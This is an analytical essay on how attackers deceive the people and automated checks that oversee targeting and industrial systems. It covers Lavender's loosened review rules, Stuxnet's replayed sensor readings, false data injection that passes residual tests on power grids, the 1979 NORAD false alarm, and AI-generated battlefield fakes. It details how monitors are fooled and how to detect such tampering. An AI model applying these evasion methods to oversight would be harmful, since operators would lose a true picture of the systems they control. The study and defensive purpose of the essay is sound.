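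False feedback can change a person's threshold for reporting a target. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancerous mass. After each block of mammograms, the experimenters told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers but that its members were missing about 40%, whatever their real scores. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, people given false feedback about both misses and false alarms raised more false alarms without missing fewer cancers. A commander who scolds reviewers for missing launchers may likewise get more approvals without improving the reviewers' judgment.

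### Israel's Lavender system

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, gives the most detailed account of approval rules loosening, in Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that software called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active members of the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets.

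Officers had previously used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the software had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described spending 20 seconds on each target and checking only that it was a man. Reviewers had made fuller checks at first but dropped them once the system seemed right most of the time.

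Israel's military, the IDF, denied to The Guardian that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

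*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, partly reconciles these accounts. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, 16 of whom described Lavender as one of the military's databases of suspected militants. Verification varied by unit. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing them talk about their role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Independent review could therefore have been an official requirement that some units ignored.

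If the magazine's account is right, the sample greatly lowered the standard of proof. With equal stakes, a believed accuracy of 90% puts the threshold at 0.11, so a reviewer should approve unless the evidence is more than nine times as typical of a false target as of a real one. A 20-second check will rarely produce such evidence. But if wrongly killing a civilian counts as nine times as serious as missing a junior militant, the threshold returns to 1, and a proper look at each case is worth the time. One source disagreed, saying that only senior commanders justified an officer's time. The formula can't settle that dispute, because the best threshold depends on how much weight the commander gives to a civilian's life.

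The main problem with the sample was that its result applied only to the list as it stood when staff checked it. Its size mattered less, because 300 people would have been enough to measure the error rate to within about three or four percentage points. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 90% of the first 10,000 names are correct, but only 60% of the next 5,000. The whole list is then 80% accurate, and only a new sample would reveal the drop.

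Checking the target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. According to B., most mistakes came from phones that militants had passed to a son, a brother or someone else. B. also had more confidence in a statistical system than in a soldier who had just lost a friend, which may have been another reason to trust the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly suggests that officers who know their own limits on a fast-moving battlefield may rely too much on machines that promise greater accuracy.

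The military had also lowered the rank needed to approve a strike, much earlier. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on October 7, the military's leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The officers needed a senior commander's approval only near sensitive places such as schools. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion from Lebanon.

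Pressure for new targets then grew because the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said many intelligence staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. One of Abraham's sources described adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

The Israeli military tightened some rules from November 2023, and by late January 2024 officers needed special permission for most strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer. This was far more permissive than the prewar rules, even though the shock of October 7 had faded.

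Both terms of the formula seem to have changed. On the first day, before Lavender had any wartime record, fear of another attack raised the harm commanders expected from a miss. The sample and the reviewers' experience then raised the share of targets believed to be real. No one has shown that enemy deception caused either change. Hamas's attack frightened Israeli commanders, but there is no evidence that Hamas intended the attack to make them approve false targets more readily, or that it fed Lavender false information to make it look accurate.

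### Whether an enemy could do it on purpose

There appears to be no documented case of an enemy deliberately making reviewers approve targets too readily. The Israeli accounts suggest that an enemy could do this, because confirmed successes and fear of a miss can loosen the rules, and an enemy can influence both. The 1973 war shows only that an enemy can exploit the opposite reaction, a reluctance to act on repeated alerts.

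Loosening the rules is also risky for the deceiver, because a lower threshold exposes real launchers as well as dummies. If an army had 10 launchers and 50 dummies, and the enemy's classifier flagged them all, lowering the reviewers' threshold from 1 to 0.25 would have two effects by the figures in the table. The army would lose about one more launcher, and the enemy would waste about 11 more missiles. With only 10 dummies, the army would still lose one more launcher, but the enemy would waste only about two more missiles. The army would also have to give up launchers or dummies beforehand to build a record of apparent successes, and it could not see whether the reviewers' threshold had moved.

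## False readings on operators' screens

An enemy who can change what appears on a reviewer's screen can deceive the reviewer without a decoy or a loosened approval rule, even if the clearing is empty, the drone's camera works perfectly, and the reviewer has plenty of time. If the false picture is a copy of a real picture of a launcher, reviewers will approve it about as often as they approve real launchers. For the trusting reviewers in the earlier example, the rate of false approval, *h*, would be 95%. Better training would hardly lower this rate, because skilled reviewers also approve real launchers.

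The same access can also hide a target. If an attacker replaces the live video with a recording of an empty clearing, neither the classifier nor the reviewer will detect a launcher that has driven in. The best-documented attack on operators' screens, at a uranium plant, concealed something in a similar way.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged the equipment controlling Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant used thousands of gas centrifuges, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. Each centrifuge had a tall rotor that spun uranium gas at very high speed. The Iranian model, the IR-1, broke often, so Iran added a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest, and if gas pressure then rose too far, other valves released the excess. Operators monitored all this on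 screens in a control room.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the fullest public analysis, describes two separate attacks. The earlier one targeted the protection system. Someone submitted a sample of its code to a virus-checking website in 2007, but no anti-virus company understood what it was. Once inside a controller, the software placed itself between the sensors and the controller's normal program. It waited for a particular set of plant conditions, recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise.

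The controller's own program kept running on the recorded readings, so it detected nothing to correct, and its commands no longer reached the valves anyway. The control-room screens and software alarms received the same recording. The remaining safeguard was the relief valves, which had their own small controllers and pressure sensors. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet recalibrated those sensors so that any pressure would register as normal.

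The attackers had therefore caused the automatic protection and the human operators to make the same error. Better-trained operators would have seen the same normal pressure. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out so that they broke early, because the sudden loss of hundreds of centrifuges would have started an investigation. The operators' screens also showed a gray dot for each centrifuge that the valves had cut off, and they were so used to these dots that a few more would not have seemed strange.

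The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It commanded an increase from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later a drop to 120 and then an increase. Langner says that Stuxnet did not replay recorded readings this time, although many accounts say it did. Instead, it suspended the controller's normal program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. A screen that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly changes in ordinary operation, so a frozen number would have looked right. It isn't certain that Natanz had such a screen.

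Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controller's code, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis by the security company Symantec. Engineers who suspected the controller would therefore have had trouble confirming their suspicion. Langner points out that experienced staff in the hall could still have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

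The way Stuxnet spread eventually led to its discovery. The later version copied itself between Windows computers using techniques elaborate enough to attract attention, and a Belarusian anti-virus company reported it in June 2010. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

### How much damage it did

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the plant, put normal breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 220 centrifuges in three months. IAEA reports show that by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of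 the plant, and those 11 held 1,804 centrifuges.

Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the centrifuge failures. Badly made parts could also have caused them, though it would then be odd that the centrifuges lasted as long as they did. No one had confirmed that Natanz used the two makes of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months but stayed well below what the machines should have produced. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the former head of Iran's atomic agency said that Iran had stopped the virus before it did harm.

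Langner also considers the outcome unclear, because outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The figure of 1,000 centrifuges dates from the period of the speed attack, which did not replay readings. Analysts can see in the code how the pressure attack's 21-second loop worked, but there is no comparable estimate of what that attack broke. Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence that false readings can fool a machine and its supervisors at the same time, but much weaker evidence of how much an attacker gains.

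### Altered displays at American plants

Attackers with far less preparation have since tampered with industrial displays. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other American agencies in April and updated in July, describes attacks on water, energy and local-government organizations. The hackers altered the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one site, the altered program kept doing its ordinary job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

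Some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. The advisory doesn't describe what the altered displays showed or how long operators believed them, so we can't judge from it how convincing they were. The attackers got in much more easily than at Natanz because these controllers were connected directly to the internet.

### Readings that agree with each other

Stuxnet's false readings were plausible because they had once been true. An attacker can also invent readings, but they then have to agree with everything else the system measures. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this for power grids, where a control center uses a large number of meters to estimate the condition of the whole network. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard linear model

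*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the true state of the grid, *H* is the known relation between the two, and *e* is the random error of the meters. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so no state fits all of them perfectly. The software finds the best-fitting state, *x̂*, and calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those *x̂* would produce. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software reports bad data.

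Suppose an attacker wants the grid's state to appear to have changed by some amount *c*. The attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, which is exactly what the meters would have added if the change were real. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, as *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) sets out, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

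That is the same residual as before, so a test that passed the honest readings will pass the false ones too.

In the simplest case, two meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 100. The best estimate is the average of their readings. The table gives the size of the residual, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the estimate.

| Case | Readings | Best estimate | Size of residual |
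|---|---|---|---|
| Both meters honest | 100.2 and 99.8 | 100 | 0.3 |
| One meter raised by 20 | 120.2 and 99.8 | 110 | 14.4 |
| Both meters raised by 20 | 120.2 and 119.8 | 120 | 0.3 |
| Both raised, with an honest third meter | 120.2, 119.8 and 100.0 | 113.3 | 16.3 |

An attacker who changes both meters equally avoids the obvious mismatch that changing only one would create. A third meter that the attacker can't reach brings the mismatch back. But data-cleaning methods commonly discard the reading that fits worst and calculate again. In the last row, they would discard the correct reading, leaving two false ones that agree, and the alarm would stop. When meters disagree in this way, operators should therefore send someone to find out which is right, because the majority can be false.

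If a drone, a radar satellite and a radio intercept all place a launcher in one clearing, an attacker who shifts only the drone's report by 500 meters creates a conflict that software can flag. If the attacker shifts all three reports to the same wrong position, they still agree, and that position looks well confirmed. A reviewer would need other evidence to notice the error, such as a map that shows a lake there.

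Malware can also falsify the same calculation on several computers. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that tampers with high-precision calculation programs. The company's researchers think it was meant to spread and produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (The Hacker News, 2026). An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's computer would then get the same wrong answer and might take it as confirmation.

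### What the attacker needs

In simulations by Liu and colleagues on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually give one chosen part of the estimate a false value by changing only 10 meters. The researchers also showed that an attacker who can't match the pattern *Hc* exactly can still do some harm if the mismatch is small enough to fall within the error that the software tolerates.

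Two other requirements are harder to meet. The attacker has to gain access to the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or to the data on its way to the control center. The attacker also has to know *H*, which changes whenever a line goes out of service for repair or equipment fails. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something odd that the residual test misses, but they only simulated the attack and did not test whether operators would notice.

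The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids. More realistic versions replace *Hx* with a nonlinear function, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out false readings that fit. But later research has reduced what an attacker must know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) presents an attack on the nonlinear model that does not require knowing the network's electrical details.

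Stuxnet needed even more specific knowledge. Falliere and colleagues guessed that it took five to ten core developers about six months, plus a copy of the plant's equipment for testing. According to Langner, almost any change to the plant's configuration would have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in a cascade. But Langner disagrees that only a government could mount a similar attack, because later attackers can copy the methods. The American cases of 2026 support this for exposed and poorly protected equipment.

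One defense follows from the equation. If the defender fully protects enough meters to determine the whole state from those meters alone, any false change *c* would require altering at least one of their readings, which the attacker can't do. The defender doesn't need to guard all 1,122 meters, but does need to choose the right ones and trust them completely.

Another defense is to check new readings against earlier ones. *Cyberattack Detection in Intelligent Grids Using Non-linear Filtering* (2018) proposes one such method. A filter generally predicts a system's next state from earlier ones, so a false jump can stand out even when all the readings at that moment agree with each other. An attacker who changes the readings slowly is harder to catch.

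Checks over time should also catch a crude replay. A 21-second loop repeats about 170 times an hour, with even the smallest flickers in each reading recurring exactly, which never happens with real sensors. Operators can also deliberately change something and see whether the readings respond. If opening a valve has no effect on the pressure shown, either the valve or the display is faulty.

### The false warning of November 9, 1979

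Information from a separate channel once helped prevent a dangerous overreaction to a false display. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. A scenario written to test the warning computers had got into the live system.

The scenario was realistic because it was designed to imitate an attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that nobody could mistake what the display showed, and that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it also appeared at other command centers. But those centers were all receiving the output of the same NORAD computer, so an officer who telephoned another center to compare screens would have heard a description of the same test.

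The other centers also received some data directly from the satellites and radars. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the bomber command's headquarters and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites that detect the heat of missile launches had found none, the radars had found no missiles from submarines, and both were working. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared.

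Ten fighters had already taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). No nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

Test software had crossed into NORAD's live display in a way that NORAD could not explain, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the failure could not be reproduced, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. In response, NORAD built a separate site for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident,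 but the request failed for lack of money.

Direct sensor data helped again the following June, when a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The number of attacking missiles appeared to be 2, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors detected no missiles, and commanders called off further action. In the best-known story from these alarms, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980.

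The November incident reassured Brown that people and duplicate channels could catch a computer's mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident, because officers might have read the same evidence differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been in crisis. A separate channel also helps only if commanders wait for it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that American planning had meanwhile moved toward launching while an attack was under way, which weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first.

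The 1979 case is good evidence for using separate channels, but that false alarm was easy to catch. It was an accident, so nobody had tried to falsify the satellites' data to match the display, and the supposed attack was so large that working sensors could hardly have missed it. Suppose a cue has an even chance of being real and a separate sensor never gives a false alarm. If that sensor would detect a real attack 99.9% of the time and shows nothing, the chance that the cue is real falls from 50% to 0.1%. If it would detect a single launcher under trees only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 38%. A reviewer who gets no confirmation of a launcher from another sensor therefore learns much less than the officers did in 1979.

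Separate sensors can also give false readings. In October 1979, a month before the false display, a radar on the American west coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch.

### Syria's radars in 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. The aircraft had crossed Syrian airspace without meeting effective air defense. Many writers have since repeated the story that Israel broke into the Syrian air-defense network and made its operators' screens show an empty sky. Such a hack would be a military counterpart to Stuxnet, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it happened.

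The story grew out of trade press reporting that autumn. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) cites unnamed American industry figures and retired officers, who suggested that Israel had used something like Suter, an American system for attacking networks from the air. Suter could reportedly show its users what enemy sensors saw, take control of those sensors, and feed in false targets, but according to the article, the mix of techniques Israel used in the raid "is not known."

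A later account suggests a cruder method. *U.S. Electronic Surveillance Monitored Israeli Attack On Syria* (Akel, 2007) relays an Aviation Week report that Israel first attacked one radar site near the Turkish border with electronic means and precision bombs. American intelligence analysts said that all of Syria's air-defense radars then went off the air for a period that included the raid. One unnamed specialist also mentioned "diversions and spoofs" of the Syrian command system through its network, but gave no details.

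The two accounts differ in what the Syrian operators would have noticed. Operators whose radar went dead would have known something was wrong, even if they could do little about it, whereas a radar showing an empty sky would have given them no reason to call anyone. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a summary by a NATO-affiliated cyber-defense center in Estonia, includes both versions and notes that some of the accounts were speculation. Israel formally took responsibility for the strike in 2018, but that did not settle how its aircraft had got through. Jamming, bombs and a network failure would be enough to explain the raid without any false picture.

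### Targeting screens

None of these cases involves an AI targeting display. The Syrian reports come closest, since they concern military operators deciding whether to fire, but they are unconfirmed. Stuxnet and the American cases show that attackers can falsify industrial displays, but not that anyone could do the same to a system such as Maven, which runs on guarded military networks and draws on far more sources than a pump controller.

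Having more sources helps only if they reach the reviewer by different routes. Comparing the video, infrared and radar feeds can expose a dummy, but if all three pass through one server, an attacker who controls it can alter them together, as with the two meters. The classifier may also receive the altered feeds, and its yellow box would then appear to confirm the false picture. Attackers can introduce some false data without a break-in, such as false ship-tracking signals, which a targeting system may automatically collect from public sources.

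A command could therefore keep at least one route that bypasses the main system, such as a direct line to the drone's crew. The reviewer could ask the crew to describe what they see, or to swing the camera to the left and back. An old recording wouldn't show the requested movement, though a sophisticated enough forgery might. The check would take perhaps a minute, longer than the 45 seconds one officer estimated for an entire decision with Maven.

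People also have to consult the separate source. The analyst's old note about the Minab site could have corrected the targeting record, but those preparing the strike missed it.

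## Fabricated open-source intelligence in targeting

Open-source intelligence is drawn from public material such as social media, commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data. Armies now collect so much of it that an enemy can put false evidence in front of targeting staff just by publishing it, for example by posting a false photograph on Telegram. This is easier than falsifying control-room readings, which requires breaking in first.

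Public material has contributed to strikes. In June 2015, General Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that analysts in Florida had noticed an Islamic State fighter bragging on social media from a headquarters building. American bombs destroyed the building about 22 hours later. In August 2022, a pro-Russian reporter posted photographs from a base of the Wagner mercenary company in Popasna, in eastern Ukraine, one of which showed a street address. Ukraine struck the base about a week later, though outsiders don't know what other intelligence it had on the site. Ukraine also invites civilians to report Russian troops through a chatbot called eVorog. Users log in with a state identity app, which makes it harder for an enemy to submit hundreds of false sightings.

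The evidence about Iran's attacks on American bases in 2026 is weaker. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, found that Google Maps labeled a headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, all of which Iranian strikes destroyed. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest. Experts told Vandermeersch that such details could have helped Iran choose targets, but that Iran had other intelligence too. If Iran used the map, a false label could in principle have made an empty hut look like a headquarters.

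### From a post to a target file

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a missile launcher beside a grain silo, with a caption in Persian. Software that follows thousands of channels copies the post, translates the caption and sorts the post by topic, and a classifier may label the launcher. Most posts go no further. A generated photograph should pass this stage, because image generators and classifiers are trained on similar pictures, and a generator prompted for a launcher will tend to produce a typical one.

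Translation can remove clues that a post is fabricated. A native speaker might notice that a foreigner wrote the caption, but the English version will probably read smoothly. If one person posts the same claim in Persian, Arabic and Russian, the three translations may differ enough to seem to come from three witnesses.

An analyst then geolocates the photograph by matching the silo, a bend in the road and the line of hills to a satellite image. The shadows may give the time of day. To verify the item, the analyst searches for earlier copies of the photograph and looks at the account's history. The item then joins the other cues on the map, perhaps as one line in a summary, such as "launcher near silo, three open sources".

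Each of these checks proves less than it seems to. Geolocation shows that the background is a real place, but not that the launcher was there. A search for earlier copies catches old photographs passed off as new, but it can't detect a newly generated picture, which has no earlier copies.

### Three reports or three copies

The greatest danger is false corroboration, in which several reports from one source appear to confirm each other. Suppose the odds that a launcher is at the silo are 1 to 20 before anyone posts a report, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the launcher is there as if it isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4.

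| The three reports | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 64 | 64 to 20 | 76% |
| Two copies of one report, and one independent witness | 16 | 16 to 20 | 44% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 | 4 to 20 | 17% |

If approving a false target is as bad as rejecting a real one, the reviewer should approve in the first row and reject in the other two. But the reviewer's screen may look the same in all three cases.

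Even 17% is too high if the enemy is known to fabricate reports. The factor of 4 could mean that a report appears for 40% of real launchers and 10% of empty sites. If the enemy then invents reports for a third of the other empty sites, reports appear for 40% of all empty sites too. A report now multiplies the odds by 1, so it doesn't change the probability that a launcher is there, however many times it is copied.

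Fabricated material can spread through many outlets without coordination. Bloggers repost it without credit, news sites rewrite the bloggers' posts, and an official account picks up the story from the news sites. Russian military bloggers have shared doctored videos that the Defense Ministry later reposted, so an analyst who counted the ministry as a second source would have counted one clip twice.

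Copying can be even harder to detect when reports come through secret channels, because an analyst who doesn't know where a foreign service got its information can't tell whether its report confirms a document or repeats it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a foreign intelligence service gave the United States reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The commission that later investigated the intelligence failures found that these reports were based on forged documents.

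The remedy is to count origins instead of reports. That takes longer than reading a summary, and sometimes nobody can find the origin. An analyst who can't rule out copying should count the reports as one.

### Generated photographs and video

People are only moderately good at recognizing generated pictures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested US government analysts in 2024. The 32 analysts judged 40 pictures of people and were right about 73% of the time overall, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*. A brief training session improved their performance.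 But the generators have also improved since 2024, and a picture of a launcher has no hands or teeth, where viewers can look for errors in generated pictures of people.

Video has become easier to fake. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of single speakers, such as official statements and studio interviews, made with seven recent video generators. People correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones, while leading detection software performed close to chance. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used videos closer to wartime material. Three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 videos and could look at 16 still frames or answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones.

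A deceiver may do better by altering real footage than by generating a whole scene. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), students and AI specialists caught only 44.5% of manipulated clips and recognized 66.9% of real ones. The best of seven conventional detectors caught 73.9% of the manipulated clips but also flagged about 44% of the real ones, so a team that used it to screen posts would discard nearly half of its good evidence. Another detector hardly ever flagged a real clip but caught only 11.9% of the manipulated ones.

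Analysts who have been warned about fakes may also reject real sightings. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 36 clips to 87 untrained viewers. The viewers correctly identified only 43% of the clips generated from text descriptions and 64% of the real ones, and they often mistook real footage of natural environments for AI-generated video. Much battlefield footage shows fields and trees, so analysts may make the same mistake.

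### Flags over Ukrainian villages

The best-documented wartime videos of this kind show Russian soldiers raising flags in places that Russia hadn't captured. In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front, counted 35 suspected cases from June to August 2026. Commercial detection software classified at least ten of them as altered with high confidence. The true number of altered videos is probably higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can see.

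Most of these videos combine real footage of a village with generated soldiers. Geolocation therefore identifies the village correctly, and some bloggers even attached maps to help. The camera pans or zooms so that the soldiers stay in view only briefly. Analysts have had to look for visual errors instead, such as a soldier far too large for the scene or a flag that melted into a roof.

Russian troops had already found a way around such inspection. Since at least September 2025, small groups have slipped into villages they couldn't hold and raised flags on camera. The videos are authentic, so forgery detectors won't flag them, but they give the same false impression of who controls the village. BBC News Ukraine's military sources said infiltration was still the main method and that units turned to AI when they couldn't get even a small group in, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian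 regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026).

### What reached Putin

On November 9, 2026, the Financial Times reported on these videos and on the false claims of victory passed up the Russian chain of command. The headline of UNN's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026) goes further, saying that Russian generals have begun showing Vladimir Putin fake victories edited with AI, but the article says only that commanders "probably" pass such videos to the president. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a fuller account, doesn't say that Putin saw any of the clips. It says that field commanders prematurely reported the capture of Dobropillia to Putin in October, and that the Defense Ministry circulated a video of a flag there that an outside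 investigator called fabricated. Ukrainian forces still held lines in the city nearly three weeks after Putin announced its fall.

The claim that Putin receives false reports is therefore better supported than the story about the videos. The practice is also older. Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report from the previous December that military and security services were already giving Putin inflated accounts. With AI, commanders can attach fabricated video to claims they might have made anyway.

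An unnamed source said a claim passes from a colonel through several generals to the General Staff and then to Putin. Each level repeats the one below, so Putin may hear that the whole chain of command agrees when nobody above the first officer has checked. Commanders then order Russian troops to advance from the village as if they held it. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине*, a repost of the UNN article, reports that in September Putin claimed 6,500 square kilometers captured since January. Open-source analysts cited by the newspaper put the gain at no more than 1,500, and the Institute for the Study of War put the net change from January to October, after Ukrainian counterattacks, at 119.

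In this case, subordinates would be deceiving their own commander to avoid punishment. The Institute for the Study of War considers the videos the work of bloggers and individual units, not a central program. In July, a Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed a regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders after the unit published an altered video. In early December, the analyst Rob Lee reported that another regiment's commander had lost the post. The Insider relays a Russian channel's story that a third commander hid the loss of ground by sending flag videos to superiors. These accounts are unconfirmed, but they suggest that the videos were intended for at least some superiors, among other viewers.

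A false report that Russian troops have captured a village could also distort targeting. Artillery crews avoid firing where they think their own troops are, so Ukrainian positions in the village might drop off the Russian target list. The published accounts describe false orders to advance, but none describes this effect.

### Altered and synthetic satellite images

A satellite image has no faces and usually no motion, so it lacks many of the familiar signs of forgery. Symeon Papadopoulos, a researcher in media verification, told the German broadcaster DW that most people know so little about such images that they will probably miss a small change (*Fact check*, 2026). Professional image analysts should do better, but the main detection studies test software, not people.

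Detectors score very well on images like those they were trained on. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) reports about 95% accuracy for its better type of model on two older collections of real and generated images. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) criticizes those collections for poor visual quality and little variety, and introduces a new one built from six sources of real images and eight recent generators. On this collection, the best detectors were right 99% of the time when the sources and generators were familiar from training, but the best score fell to 82% when both were new.

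That drop is larger than it sounds. The table shows how often the software classifies real and fake pictures as real. The last column, the first percentage divided by the second, shows how much that result should multiply the odds that a picture is authentic.

| Who or what judged | Real items called real | Fakes called real | Odds of authenticity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, manipulated clips (*Reality Perception Gap*) | 66.9% | 55.5% | 1.2 |
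| People, generated speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| Software, unfamiliar satellite images (Arndt and colleagues) | 93% | 28% | 3.3 |
| Software, familiar satellite images (Arndt and colleagues) | 99% | 1% | 99 |

An enemy will use a generator that is new to the defender's software, so the third row is the case to plan for. In that case, a verdict of "real" adds less evidence than one of the independent witnesses at the silo.

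A deceiver can also copy a real aircraft from one part of a picture to another, which leaves nearly every pixel authentic. Arndt and colleagues tested software that marks the altered area, scoring it from 0 to 1 on how closely its marks matched the actual alteration. A model trained on an older collection of images scored 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on a new one. Training on the new collection raised the score on it to 0.80, but copied objects were still among the hardest alterations to find.

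During the war on Iran, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. The post drew more than 950,000 views. The "before" picture matched a February 2025 Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, down to the positions of the parked vehicles. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that the "after" picture carried an invisible Google watermark identifying it as at least partly AI-generated.

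Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and authentic satellite pictures show damage there. An analyst seeking to confirm the fabricated picture would have found reports of an attack, a matching layout and genuine damage at the base, but none of these established that the damage in the picture was real. If Iran's planners had relied on such a picture for battle damage assessment, they might have crossed a working radar off their target list.

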